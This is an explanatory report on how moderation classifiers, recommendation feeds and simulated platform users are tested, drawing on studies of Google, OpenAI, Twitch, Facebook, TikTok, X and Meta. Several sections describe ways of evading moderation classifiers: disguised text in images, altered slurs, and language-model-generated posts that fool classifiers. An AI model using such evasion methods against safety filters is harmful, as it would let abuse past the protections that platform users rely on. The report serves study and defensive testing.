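The reported error rates were as high as 83.9% for Google's service, 51% for Baidu's and 82.5% for Huawei's. Each figure is that service's worst result for any one kind of change. For some other kinds, the Baidu and Huawei services made no errors.

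The error-finding rate is the share of generated test cases that a service gets wrong, which is very different from the share of real harmful content it misses. Google's service missed 327 of 1,633 abusive messages (20%) before anyone altered them. In the sample of real messages, about 8% of the harmful ones contained deliberate changes. If 8% of all abusive messages contained such changes, and each used the one that worked best against Google's service, the service would miss about a quarter of abusive messages, and most of the ones it missed would be unaltered.

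The error-finding rate can also make a weak classifier look better than it is. Huawei's service flagged only 598 of 1,515 abusive messages in their original form. The other 917 do not count towards the rate, because the researchers altered only messages that the service had flagged.

The same group then tested moderation of text inside images. For *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram and two Chinese platforms, and found 240 that were both harmful and deliberately disguised. They derived 21 transformations from these, which alter the lettering, the layout or the whole image. Their testing tool, OASIS, turns a harmful sentence into an image and applies one of the transformations.

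Commercial services from Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent failed on up to 100% of images made to defeat the software, depending on the transformation. The same services caught an average of 97.8% of 150 ordinary harmful images from the internet.

The OASIS study also recorded how often each of its 21 disguises appeared in 240 real images. Google's service failed on about 56% of the images with abusive text when all disguises are weighted equally, but on about 35% when they are weighted by how often they appeared. The service failed only 6% of the time on the most common disguise, which was found in 46% of the real images, while seven others appeared in just one image each.

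Even the weighted figure may be too high. The researchers collected images that were still online, so their sample probably under-represents disguises that the platforms had already detected.

In both studies, people rated the generated items as realistic, with average scores above 4 out of 5. But users may not actually post such variants, even if they are believable.

The figures are now mainly of historical interest because the services have had years to change, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as that service's last day. The methods are still useful, and an operator can apply them before every release and learn more from each failure than the outside researchers could. For example, when its software lets a disguised image through, the operator can check whether the software failed to read the words or read them and misclassified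 them.

### How OpenAI tested its own classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is an unusually detailed account of an operator's own work in this area. It describes how OpenAI built a classifier for sexual, hateful and violent text, harassment and self-harm. OpenAI designed the classifier to screen text going into and out of language models rather than posts in a feed, but faced a similar shortage of examples. Only about 0.04% of the prompts it sampled involved self-harm.

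To find more examples, the team used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine what people label next. They scored a large random sample of real traffic with the classifier, then selected some texts at random, some for their high scores, and some for scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. People labelled the selected texts, and the team retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

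In an experiment, about 40% of the texts chosen this way contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random. The random texts were still needed to find violations with very low scores.

For categories with too few real examples, the team had GPT-3, an early large language model, write more. To vary the results, software filled a template with random combinations of details such as the subject, narrator, type of text and writing level. People then labelled the texts.

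The team also checked whether the classifier was flagging unsafe texts for the wrong reasons. Software removed words from each flagged text one at a time for as long as the classifier's confidence stayed high. On average, this cut a text from 722 characters to 16. The team estimated that about 97% of these remnants were unsafe. Among the rest, they found cases where the classifier had relied on punctuation or had apparently memorised a training example.

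Before each release, staff red-teamed the new version to find weaknesses that the test data had not revealed. They discovered that a hash sign raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The word "black" also raised it, even in a sentence about disliking black cats. The team wrote templates that paired the same insulting phrases with groups of people and with objects, and added 69,000 synthetic examples generated from them to the training data.

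The effect on real traffic was measured with a score that summarises precision and recall across all cut-offs, where 1 is perfect. For hateful content, the synthetic examples raised the score from 0.417 to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled examples of real traffic raised it to 0.843. For extremely graphic violence, the synthetic examples lowered the score from 0.165 to 0.093, and real traffic then raised it to 0.443. The synthetic examples helped to fix particular faults, but they were a poor substitute for real traffic.

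Markov and colleagues wrote that red-teaming each version of a classifier by hand would not scale. A language model can automate much of the search for failures by writing new posts, which the tester runs through the classifier. The tester keeps the posts where the verdict differs from the intended label and asks the language model for more like them. This can find failures that nobody had thought to test for.

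Labelling the variants is harder to automate than generating them. A model asked for a hateful post sometimes writes a harmless one, and if the post is still labelled hateful, a classifier that correctly allows it is marked wrong. OpenAI had a similar problem in training, where its classifier got worse after the team added many generated texts labelled from their prompts instead of by people.

### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

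An outside audit of AutoMod, the tool that filters live chat on the video-streaming site Twitch, also used automatic generation. AutoMod holds suspect messages until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. Streamers can adjust its strictness separately for different kinds of content.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, set up streams whose chats only they could see. One automated account posted messages, a second recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third received AutoMod's notices of which messages it had held and why. For the main test, they sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets with all the discrimination filters set to maximum.

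| Dataset | Contents | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Texts written to fool hate speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written texts, with hate mostly implied | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real posts, with hate mostly implied | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful messages and let through the other 78%. On DynaHate, which supplied a large share of the hateful messages, it blocked hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, so it was almost no help in telling them apart. Judging by the dataset sizes, AutoMod would have blocked only about 9% of the hateful messages in the other three datasets combined. The 22% is an average over the four datasets the researchers chose, and the rate in ordinary Twitch chat may be higher or lower.

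To find out what AutoMod was reacting to, the researchers took 110 offensive messages it had missed, none containing a slur, and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. It also blocked most harmless sentences in a second test, for which the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o use 20 sensitive phrases in educational, supportive or otherwise harmless ways. Twitch's guidelines allow some such words when the speaker's good intent is clear, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at maximum.

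These sentences were deliberately difficult, so the 98.5% figure does not apply to ordinary conversation. Raising AutoMod's strictness didn't help much with implied hate either. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, it caught 5.3% of hateful messages at its lowest active setting and 6.4% at its highest.

AutoMod also often missed sensitive phrases after small changes in wording. The researchers had GPT-4o write sentences around 50 such phrases and then alter the phrases in six ways that a person could still read. AutoMod blocked every sentence with an unaltered phrase, but only 0% to 42% of the altered ones, depending on the kind of change. But it recognised some of the most notorious slurs in nearly all their altered forms. In another test, it made the same decisions about 100 hateful messages whether or not harmless messages came between them, which suggests that it judged each message on its own.

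Shukla and colleagues sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025. Twitch repeatedly banned their automated accounts, so they had to create 30 developer accounts to finish. Some messages reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's queue. Most of these contained slurs, so the researchers suspected that an earlier, site-wide filter had blocked them. Twitch's own staff could run the same test without the bans and see which filter stopped each message. The researchers sent Twitch their findings before publication.

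### When the correct label is in doubt

All these tests assume that their labels are correct. In the AutoMod audit, a post from SBIC counted as hateful only if every annotator found it offensive. A post that most but not all annotators found offensive counted as harmless, so some of the "wrongful" blocks may have been reasonable. The annotators had also judged whether posts were offensive, not whether they broke Twitch's rules. For ToxiGen, the researchers chose texts using the original prompts and another classifier's scores, so some of AutoMod's apparent mistakes could be that classifier's errors.

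The choice of dataset can affect a measured error rate as much as the choice of classifier. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. Perspective missed 20.9% of the hateful comments in one dataset of long, mostly explicit texts, and 75.4% of those in ToxiGen. A reported miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test set.

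Their datasets were also half hateful and half harmless, which inflates precision. Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless comments in the first dataset, where its precision was about 96%. If only one comment in 1,000 were hateful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 2%.

Hartmann and colleagues relied less on labels by using a comparison similar to metamorphic testing. They took neutral sentences, replaced the name of a dominant group with that of a marginalised one, and compared the scores. A large difference suggests bias even if neither sentence is labelled. This comparison and an analysis of how much each word contributed to a score showed that the services often treated a group's name as a sign of hate.

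Reclaimed slurs pose a harder problem because the right label depends on who is speaking. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, assuming that its author also belonged to the group. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the systems' verdicts scored between −0.10 and 0.30 against the majority label for the three slurs combined.

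Some of this disagreement came from the design of the test. WildGuard, a system for screening conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as a "harmful request", which the researchers counted as calling it derogatory. A system given only a post's text also cannot reliably determine whether the author belongs to the group. An operator may know more from the user's profile and past posts, but using that information to infer someone's race or sexuality would raise serious privacy problems.

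The annotators also disagreed with each other, and a majority vote hides this. An operator could measure how often one annotator agrees with the majority of the others and use that rate as a realistic target for its classifier. HateCheck avoids the problem by keeping only cases that nearly everyone labels the same way, but this also removes many of the posts that cause disputes in practice.

### Repairs that fit only the test

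The obvious way to repair a failure that testers find is to add it to the training data. In the MTTM study, the researchers retrained a classifier of their own on 300 altered messages that had fooled it. Its error-finding rates, which had ranged from 12% to 81%, all fell to 6% or less. Its accuracy on ordinary messages fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%.

This is encouraging, but the second test used the same kinds of change as the retraining, so it could not show whether the classifier would detect banned content changed in ways it had not been trained on. To find out, an operator would have to reserve some kinds of change for testing only.

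Training a classifier on test examples to fix its errors can create new ones. OpenAI's classifier was trained partly on examples from the HateCheck test set, including 21 that contained the phrase "all immigrants". Seventeen of these were hateful, and the classifier began to treat the phrase itself as hateful. An operator that trains on HateCheck's examples also can no longer use them as an independent test.

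A change to the written instructions can have a similar effect. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy given to ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its score on their test rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.06 for derogatory posts and 0.13 for reclaimed ones. The added sentence had mostly made ShieldGemma more lenient, which improved its score because 59% of the test posts were reclaimed uses. On a platform where most uses of these slurs were abusive, the same change could let more abuse through.

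## Test accounts that follow the recommendations

Testers use test accounts to see how the ranking system changes one person's feed over several days, which a test set cannot show because it consists of separate posts.

Testers start with a persona, for example a 13-year-old who likes dancing, and give the account a suitable age, location and initial follows. They also write rules for what the account will watch, like, join or skip. The account then runs for a fixed time while software saves each recommendation and its position. Afterwards, people or a classifier label the saved items.

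Testers need to compare the test account with a control account that differs in only one respect, such as never watching a dieting video to the end. Without a control, if 8% of the videos recommended to a test account are about dieting, testers can't tell whether the account's behaviour caused that or whether every new account is getting the same videos that week. They also need several copies of both accounts, because even identical accounts rarely receive identical feeds. New posts appear between visits, and the operator may have put the accounts in different A/B tests.

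The best-known self-tests with such accounts came out through leaks and a lawsuit, and they were simpler than this.

### Carol's Journey to QAnon

In 2019, Facebook researchers set up new accounts, including one for an invented user named Carol. VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* reports that the accounts followed a few high-quality or verified pages of interest to conservatives, such as those of Fox News, Donald Trump and Melania Trump. The researchers called their report *Carol's Journey to QAnon*. QAnon is a conspiracy theory that claims Trump is fighting a secret ring of child abusers.

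Within one day, the pages that Facebook recommended to Carol had "devolved toward polarizing content". Within two days they included conspiracy theories, and in less than a week the researchers saw a QAnon recommendation. Carol's News Feed changed more slowly. By the second week it was mostly misleading or false content, and in the third the researchers described an "intensifying mix" of misinformation, polarizing memes and conspiracy content, as quoted in CBS News' *Internal Facebook documents detail how misinformation spreads to users*.

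Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked the unpublished study and quoted it in a 2021 complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which alleged that the company had misled investors. Facebook replied that the study was "a study of a hypothetical user" and a perfect example of the research it does to improve its systems. The company said the study had helped inform its decision to remove QAnon from the platform.

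Carol could not represent Facebook's users, as the company said, but the same software chose recommendations for her and for real people, some of whom followed the same pages. The study's results can't show whether an account that started by following other pages would have drifted as quickly, or how many conservatives ever received such a recommendation. An employee who left in late 2020 wrote that Facebook had known for over a year that its recommendations could quickly lead users to conspiracy theories. In the same note, the employee praised the recommendations team for "impressive strides" and blamed the company for hesitating to ban groups like QAnon.

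Facebook also said that it had stopped recommending political groups. The news organisation The Markup checked this with a panel of real users who shared what Facebook showed them. The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021) reports that the panel was still receiving recommendations for partisan groups in January 2021, and that Facebook blamed "technical issues" when it answered Congress the next month.

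Leaked documents describe two reasons Facebook still recommended political groups it meant to block. Its servers and users' devices stored lists of recommended groups and in some cases updated them only every 24 to 48 hours, so a group could still appear after Facebook had classified it as political. The classification also depended on the group's last seven days of posts, so a political group that posted about other things for a week came off the blocked list, and Facebook could recommend it again. A test account run for one day could easily have missed the second fault. Running one for several weeks and checking each recommended group against the blocked list would have given a much better chance of finding it.

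The Markup found more political groups among the recommendations in June. Facebook replied that even if it should not have recommended any of them, they made up just 0.2% of the groups it had recommended to the panel. The share of panelists who saw one could be much larger. If each panelist received 100 recommendations, 0.2% could mean that one in five did.

### An account that accepted everything

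On February 4, 2019, a Facebook researcher opened an account for an invented user in the Indian state of Kerala. For three weeks the account followed every recommendation to join a group, watch a video or explore a page, according to The New York Times' *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech*.

In the leaked note, the researcher described a "near constant barrage" of nationalist content, misinformation and violence. Saaliq and Pathi (2021), in *Facebook has struggled to curb divisive content in India*, report that groups that had seemed harmless filled with false news and anti-Pakistan and anti-Muslim posts. The researcher wrote that they had seen more images of dead people in those three weeks than in their entire life, and pointed to "blind spots" in Facebook's handling of local-language content.

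During the test, militants in Kashmir killed more than 40 Indian soldiers and brought India and Pakistan close to war. The researcher acknowledged that these were not average weeks, but argued that they showed how such content "could totally take over" in a crisis. The test supports that narrower claim. To separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the news, Facebook would have had to run the same rule again in a quieter month or, at the same time, run a second account that ignored all recommendations. Facebook said that the study "inspired deeper, more rigorous analysis" of its recommendations and contributed to changes in them.

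### TikTok's filter-bubble experiments

TikTok employees opened new accounts to see how quickly the feed would fill with one kind of content, a state the company calls a filter bubble. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024) quotes one of them: "it took me 20 mins to drop into 'negative' filter bubble". This employee had first followed several "painhub" and "sadnotes" accounts, and reported feeling sadder afterwards despite starting in high spirits. Another employee noticed many videos that mentioned suicide.

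The complaint does not give the number of accounts, the date, or the point at which a feed counted as a negative bubble. News reports on the same filing add little about the method. RTÉ's *Internal TikTok documents reveal moderation failures and concerns* notes that many of the documents are undated and that some are from as late as May 2022. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024), in *States probed TikTok for years*, attribute a warning that filter bubbles "can serve potentially harmful content expeditiously" to a separate safety presentation from 2020.

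The quotations come from the same accidentally published passages as the leakage rates, and TikTok's objection about cherry-picking applies to both. A judge later sealed the complaint. The Scott Circuit Court (2026) denied TikTok's motion to dismiss, which lets the case continue but does not establish that the allegations are true.

The 20-minute figure is one employee's impression, and the count starts from a feed that the employee had deliberately steered towards sadness. TikTok could have measured the effect by having people label the videos without knowing which account had received them, then comparing the share of negative videos in each five-minute period with the share on an account that followed nobody. Another internal document quoted in the complaint makes the broader claim that users enter filter bubbles after 30 minutes in one sitting. TikTok later tested protections against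 such bubbles on real users and reportedly left about 15 million of them in an unprotected control group (Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026)).

### From scripts to language models

An employee scrolling by hand can run only a few accounts and will not behave the same way each time. A script can run hundreds of accounts, and might watch every video with certain hashtags to the end and skip everything else. But many relevant videos have no useful hashtag, and a person interested in a subject does not watch every video about it.

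KInIT, a Slovak research institute, built a system that runs test accounts on TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Software transcribes each video's sound, and a language model uses the transcript, title and description to classify the video's topic and, where relevant, its stance. A fixed rule then uses that classification to choose the account's action. In a study of polarising topics, the accounts watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched their persona's topic and stance, and skipped most others after a second or two.

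The model has to judge each video within a few seconds. A short video may last only 10 to 15 seconds, so the platform may count a longer delay as a sign of interest. People also have to help create the accounts, because platforms ask for phone verification or set puzzles meant to stop bots.

KInIT's *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) reports that the chosen model, GPT-4.1, identified the topic correctly 95% to 98% of the time in tests on 350 human-labelled videos. All the topic errors were false positives, which matter more in a real feed, where relevant videos may be scarce. Accuracy for US politics was 96.5%, which would mean seven errors if the test used the 50 political videos and 150 others. At that rate, a feed of 1,000 videos with only 50 about politics would produce about 44 false positives. The account might then watch and like some of these, and the platform's recommendations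 would adapt to an interest the persona was not meant to have.

### An audit of X with 1,120 accounts

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) let the language model choose the action as well. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political types, and gave each one to 80 accounts on X. The accounts ran from November 5, 2024, the day of the presidential election, to November 28.

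Each account first chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. It was then scheduled to browse eight times a day for about ten minutes, half the time in the For You feed, which X's ranking system selects, and half in the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. For every post, OpenAI's GPT-4o received the text and the persona's description and chose to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The instructions encouraged it to like, follow or read replies at least once every five posts.

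The accounts were shown posts more than 200,000 times. About 215,000 sessions were planned, so this was roughly one post per planned session, which suggests that many sessions ended early or never took place. Temporary account locks were one cause. The researchers found no evidence that the losses differed between the groups they compared.

The table gives the average share of each kind of post in the two feeds. The For You column follows from the other two.

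| Kind of post | Following | For You | Relative change (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% (+9.1 to +19.8) |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% (+15.8 to +31.9) |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% (−14.6 to +2.1) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% (+23.7 to +41.6) |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% (+14.4 to +69.7) |

The 39% rise in toxic posts amounts to about 1.5 more per hundred posts. The share of toxic posts was 80% higher in the For You feed for left-leaning personas, but there was no clear difference for right-leaning personas. Right-leaning posts increased by 22% to 25% for both groups, and left-leaning posts fell by 17% for right-leaning personas.

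These percentages depend partly on which accounts GPT-4o chose for the personas to follow. If it picked unusually polite accounts for the left-leaning personas, their Following feeds would contain few toxic posts, and an ordinary For You feed would look more toxic by comparison. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the personas don't follow, so the comparison measures the whole effect of switching feeds, not just the effect of ranking.

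The second part of the experiment is closer to a laboratory test. Of each persona's 80 accounts, 20 had a profile that matched the persona. Three other groups of 20 each had one changed signal: a different birth date, a display name suggesting another gender, or an internet address in another place. The instructions to GPT-4o stayed the same, which allows a direct comparison:

effect of a signal = average result with the changed signal − average result with the original signal, for accounts with the same persona

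Existing audits usually change a user's profile and behaviour together, so their results cannot show which of the two the platform responded to. Here the accounts follow the same instructions, but their histories can differ. If a later birth date brings one different post on the first day, the account may like it and receive more posts like it. The result therefore includes both X's first response to the profile signal and everything that followed from it.

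The signals made little difference when averaged over all personas. Two of 18 effects passed the usual 5% threshold, and neither survived a correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects passed, when chance alone would produce about 13. Joint tests across all personas also rejected the hypothesis of no effect. Morosini and colleagues conclude that the same signal can push different users' feeds in opposite directions. Because each group had only 20 accounts, they treat the results for individual personas as exploratory and do not rely on any single effect. They also caution that X may weight profile signals differently for established users than for new accounts like theirs.

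### What an operator could add

Morosini and colleagues could not rerun X's ranking of the same posts for an older user, so they needed many copies of each account. An operator could save the candidate posts, the account's history and the version of the ranking model at a given moment, then change the user's age and rank the same posts again. Any difference in ranking would come from the age, provided the software made no random choices.

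Replaying a whole session is harder because the recorded likes no longer apply once the new ranking puts a different post at the top. The user never saw that post, so the tester has to let the rule or language model choose new reactions from then on.

The operator can also log why each item appeared: which part of the system proposed it, which reactions the model predicted, and whether the system demoted it. In Carol's case, such a log might have shown whether Facebook recommended a QAnon page because people who followed Trump also followed it, or because the page was growing quickly across Facebook. In the first case, the operator would need to change how the system matches users to pages, and in the second, it would need to check fast-growing pages.

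An operator can exempt its own test accounts from bot detection and keep their likes out of the data that trains the ranking model. It should check that these accounts still go through the same ranking steps as other accounts. Morosini and colleagues suggest that platforms could also run populations of such accounts in a closed copy of the service before releasing a change.

### From a path to a number of people

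If one test account reaches self-harm videos within an hour, a path to them exists, but the chance that an identical account would also reach them could be anywhere from about 5% to 100%, at 95% confidence. If 20 identical accounts are run and none reaches such videos, the chance for each account could still be as high as 14%, at the same confidence level.

More copies make this estimate more precise, but they still describe only one persona. To estimate the number of real users affected, the operator also has to know how many of them behave like it:

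share of users led there = share who behave like the persona × chance that such an account is led there

If one user in 1,000 behaves like the persona and 60% of such accounts reach the content, the path affects 0.06% of users. On a platform with 100 million users, that is 60,000 people. Others may reach the same content by different paths, so a full estimate would add up the figures for many personas. Test accounts provide the 60% figure, but the one-in-1,000 figure has to come from the operator's records of real users.

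The rule of behaviour affects both factors. Hardly anyone accepts every recommendation, as the Indian account did, and most new TikTok users don't begin by following several accounts devoted to sadness. A Wall Street Journal chart, reproduced in the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint, shows how directly a feed can follow the rule. A bot that rewatched gambling videos received more of them until its programmers had it linger on weight-loss videos instead, and the feed soon changed too. A tester can measure this dependence by running the same persona with several rules, from scrolling past everything to accepting everything. Harmful content is a much more serious problem if the account that merely scrolls reaches it than if only the account that accepts everything does, because few users are likely to reach it in the second case.

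Research on real users gives some reason to expect that few people have feeds like Carol's. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed studies of online misinformation and found that exposure to false and inflammatory content was low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe of people strongly motivated to seek it out. This is compatible with the Carol study, but it casts doubt on the assumption that most people with such feeds started from mainstream pages, as Carol did, and weren't looking for anything extreme.

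An operator could test that assumption by comparing test accounts with the real feeds they are meant to imitate. It would copy a real user's follows and viewing history into two test accounts, then have one repeat the user's actual choices and the other follow a fixed rule, such as always watching the top recommendation. If the first account's feed did not resemble the real user's, the copy would be too inaccurate to use. If it did, and the fixed-rule account received much less extreme content, the user's own choices would account for much of the difference. If both accounts received equally extreme content, the recommendations could have led the user to it without any deliberate search.

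## Simulated users on the real platform

A test account usually acts alone, but many harms on a social platform involve at least two people, such as a scammer and a target or a drug dealer and a buyer. Staff can't stage such encounters with real users, so Facebook built a system in which software agents play both roles.

In *WES*, Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020) described the general approach, which they called web-enabled simulation, and Facebook's version of it, WW. WW is a scaled-down Facebook where simulated users befriend and message one another through the same back-end code that serves real users. An ordinary simulation would replace those hundreds of millions of lines of code with a simplified model. If an engineer accidentally breaks a privacy check in the real code, a simulated user in WW can get past it, while a simplified model would still contain a working check.

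The team attributed up to a quarter of Facebook's most serious bugs to interactions between users. At least a tenth of those bugs had symptoms that software could check for automatically.

### The parts of WW

Each agent is a program that operates one test user. It takes actions, which can change something on the platform, and makes observations, which can't. Reading a message involves both, because fetching the message may mark it as read, while looking at the text changes nothing. Engineers could let an agent that only observes look at real data, but they have to keep agents that act isolated from real users.

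A layer called the mechanism sits between the agents and the platform and determines what the agents can do and see. Engineers can adjust it to test a change, such as an hourly limit on how many messages an account may send, without rewriting the platform's code. A monitor records what happens for later analysis.

The mechanism and the platform's privacy rules keep the agents apart from real users, and other controls keep their activity out of the company's statistics. In the 2020 version, agents called the back-end code directly instead of using the app, so WW could not have detected, for example, a scam-reporting button that was hidden on small screens.

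Some agents follow fixed rules, while others learn by trial and error, a technique called reinforcement learning. A learning agent observes the platform, chooses an action and receives a new observation, sometimes with a numerical reward. The training software then adjusts the agent to make it more likely to repeat actions that led to rewards. A simulated clock advances, another agent takes its turn, and the run continues until it reaches a set goal, such as a number of steps.

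### Getting in a scammer's way

To simulate a scam, WW needs at least two agents. One plays the scammer and receives a reward for finding suitable targets. Rule-based agents play the targets and behave as likely victims would. A search program tries different settings of the mechanism and scores each one by how much it impedes the scammer. Results vary by chance, so the software can average the scores over many parallel runs.

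A search with only that aim could succeed by blocking all contact between strangers. The engineers therefore also require that a new setting have little or no noticeable effect on ordinary users. Suppose one setting cuts the number of targets the scammer finds from 50 a day to 5 but blocks 4% of ordinary friend requests, while another cuts it to 15 and blocks 0.1%. The search can identify both settings, but someone at the company has to choose between them.

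This approach can stop scams without detecting scammers. For example, if the platform hid likely victims from strangers' searches, it would also hinder scammers that its classifiers had missed.

Ahlgren and colleagues withheld the technical details as too sensitive to publish. They also did not report how much of the simulated harmful behaviour, such as scams, Facebook's safeguards stopped, or whether any setting found this way reached the real platform. That July, Facebook (2020) described similar agents that try to buy guns or drugs, but said the project was still at a "research-only stage".

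### Testing the simulator itself

If the scammer finds more targets after an engineer edits the code, the edit may have weakened a safeguard, the simulator may have a bug, or the difference may be chance. Testers normally settle such questions by comparing a program's output with the right answer. *Testing of and with Cyber-cyber Digital Twins* (Harman and Bojarczuk, 2022) pointed out that the right output of a simulator like WW is inherently unknowable. Engineers need the simulation because they don't already know how many targets the scammer should find.

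To test the simulator without knowing the correct results, Facebook used MIA (Metamorphic Interaction Automaton), which applies metamorphic testing to whole simulation runs. For instance, adding targets and changing nothing else should not, on average, reduce the number a simulated scammer finds, so a drop in the average means something is wrong.

*Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing* (Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues, 2021) reports that MIA had more than 40 such tests. MIA commented automatically on relevant code changes, and a useful part of the suite finished within 20 minutes, soon enough for engineers to see the results while reviewing a change. When run online, about half of all tests could pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. An offline mode reduced that share to zero.

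Without that improvement, engineers would soon have learned to ignore the alarms. But stable results don't show that the simulator's agents behave like people, because a simulator can be wrong in the same way every time. *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins*, a later paper about WW, treats validating simulation results as a continuing research problem.

### From a user's report to a removal

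By 2022 Meta was using WW to test part of its moderation system. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues, 2023) describes ALPACAS, a tool that checks what happens after a user reports a post. In the paper's example, one agent posts a live video and another reports it for unauthorised sales. A third agent plays the human reviewer and orders the video deleted. The test passes only if the platform then deletes it.

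Engineers had previously written these tests by hand. ALPACAS builds them from logs of real reports and uses what the platform did at the time as the expected result. It produced 2,464 candidate tests from more than 3 million log entries, and these passed 31% of the time on average. Meta kept the 39 tests that had run more than 50 times and passed more than 95% of those runs. Their average pass rate was 99.84%.

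Meta selected these tests because they almost always passed, so that a later failure would probably indicate a new fault. The 99.84% therefore does not mean that moderation worked that often. Some of the rejected tests may have failed because the safeguard itself was unreliable. Tuli and colleagues acknowledged that the selection could disproportionately remove tests of the less predictable parts of the system.

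The candidates covered an average of 24.1% of the types of violation in the logs, up from 3.5% with handwritten tests. The 39 tests that Meta kept covered a narrower range than the candidates.

ALPACAS tests whether the platform carries out a reviewer's decision. It does not check whether the decision was right, and it did not cover the classifiers that look for violations before anyone reports them. Because its expected results are based on past behaviour, it would also miss a fault that had always been there. It found faults in areas such as logging and updates, but Meta did not publish their number or details, to avoid helping attackers.

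### Test users with a history

A newly created test user has no friends, groups or old messages, so tests that use one never run much of an app's code. In *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations*, Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues (2024) had test users post, comment and message one another in WW to build a history. Sapienz, Meta's automatic testing tool, then explored five apps (Facebook and Messenger for iPhone and Android, and Instagram for Android) using these accounts and, for comparison, empty ones.

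| | Empty accounts | Accounts with a history | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code markers reached | 3,426 | 4,578 | 38% |
| Endpoints reached (mostly app screens) | 1,127 | 1,718 | 61% |
| Different crashes found in ten versions | 260 | 560 | 115% |

The first two increases slightly overstate the gains because they count everything that only the accounts with a history reached, without subtracting what only the empty accounts reached, such as welcome screens for new users. The net gains are 34% and 52%.

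Facebook for Android accounted for 266 of the 300 additional crashes. In the other four apps combined, the number of crashes rose 24%, from 140 to 174.

All these faults are crashes. The study did not measure whether the apps showed or removed harmful content, so it would not have detected a feed that recommended self-harm videos to a child.

Meta's staff can also take over a simulated user and try out features by hand in a separate population called the Test Universe. It had about 82,000 test users by August 2023, and more than 21,000 employees had used it since November 2022. Employees grew tired of random synthetic posts, so Meta let them choose subjects that interested them. This probably helped adoption, but filling the Test Universe with posts that employees enjoy makes it poorly suited to testing how a feed handles posts that would upset them.

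### Real code, modelled behaviour

Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish platform realism, how much a simulation uses the real platform, from end user realism, how closely its agents act like real people. WW has platform realism by design, but its end user realism depends on the agents.

Some tests don't need simulated users to behave very realistically. Engineers could catch certain faults in Messenger by having agents message one another regularly and watching for a drop in the number of messages. A test of defences against scammers, however, needs both the scammers and the ordinary users they target to behave realistically. If the simulated targets trust anyone who sends a friendly greeting, the simulated scammer will learn to send greetings, and engineers will strengthen the platform against a scam that would fool few real people.

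The more serious problem is that simulations can miss attacks nobody has imagined. Unlike a fixed script, a learning agent can combine its available actions in ways its designers did not expect, but it can't use an action they left out. If agents can only send messages and friend requests, none will discover that buying an old, trusted account gets around the limits on new ones. An agent rewarded for finding targets also has no reason to flood the reporting system with false complaints about its critics.

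Ahlgren and colleagues proposed future research on training both sides together, so that the agents learn to get around each new defence while the search looks for a better one. This would help against attackers who adapt, but still only within the actions and rewards that the engineers provided.

Another approach aims for variety instead of realism. *Socialz* (Zanartu, Treude and Wagner, 2024) started with records of 1,523 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers' software added and deleted interactions at random, favouring changes that spread the users more evenly by activity, influence and mix of actions. When they ran the result on their own copy of GitLab, a similar platform, they encountered 6,907 errors and could not diagnose about 40% of them. Meta's engineers could trace such errors more easily. But the method only varies users along the features its designers chose.

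An operator could measure how well its agents discover new attacks by testing them on old ones. It would train agents on an earlier version of the platform, without any information about attacks that later succeeded there, and count how many of those attacks they rediscovered. If they found 6 out of 20, the operator would know that finding no attacks on the current platform would not rule out many undiscovered ones. The true discovery rate could be even lower, because the 20 include only attacks that somebody eventually noticed.

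### Language models as users

A language model could make simulated users less predictable, because it has learned from a wide range of human writing and does not need a rule for every reply. Alshahwan and colleagues suggested using such models to generate test users' posts and interactions. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta reviewed Meta's automated testing in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025). By then, Meta's newer testing work used language models mainly to write tests of code.

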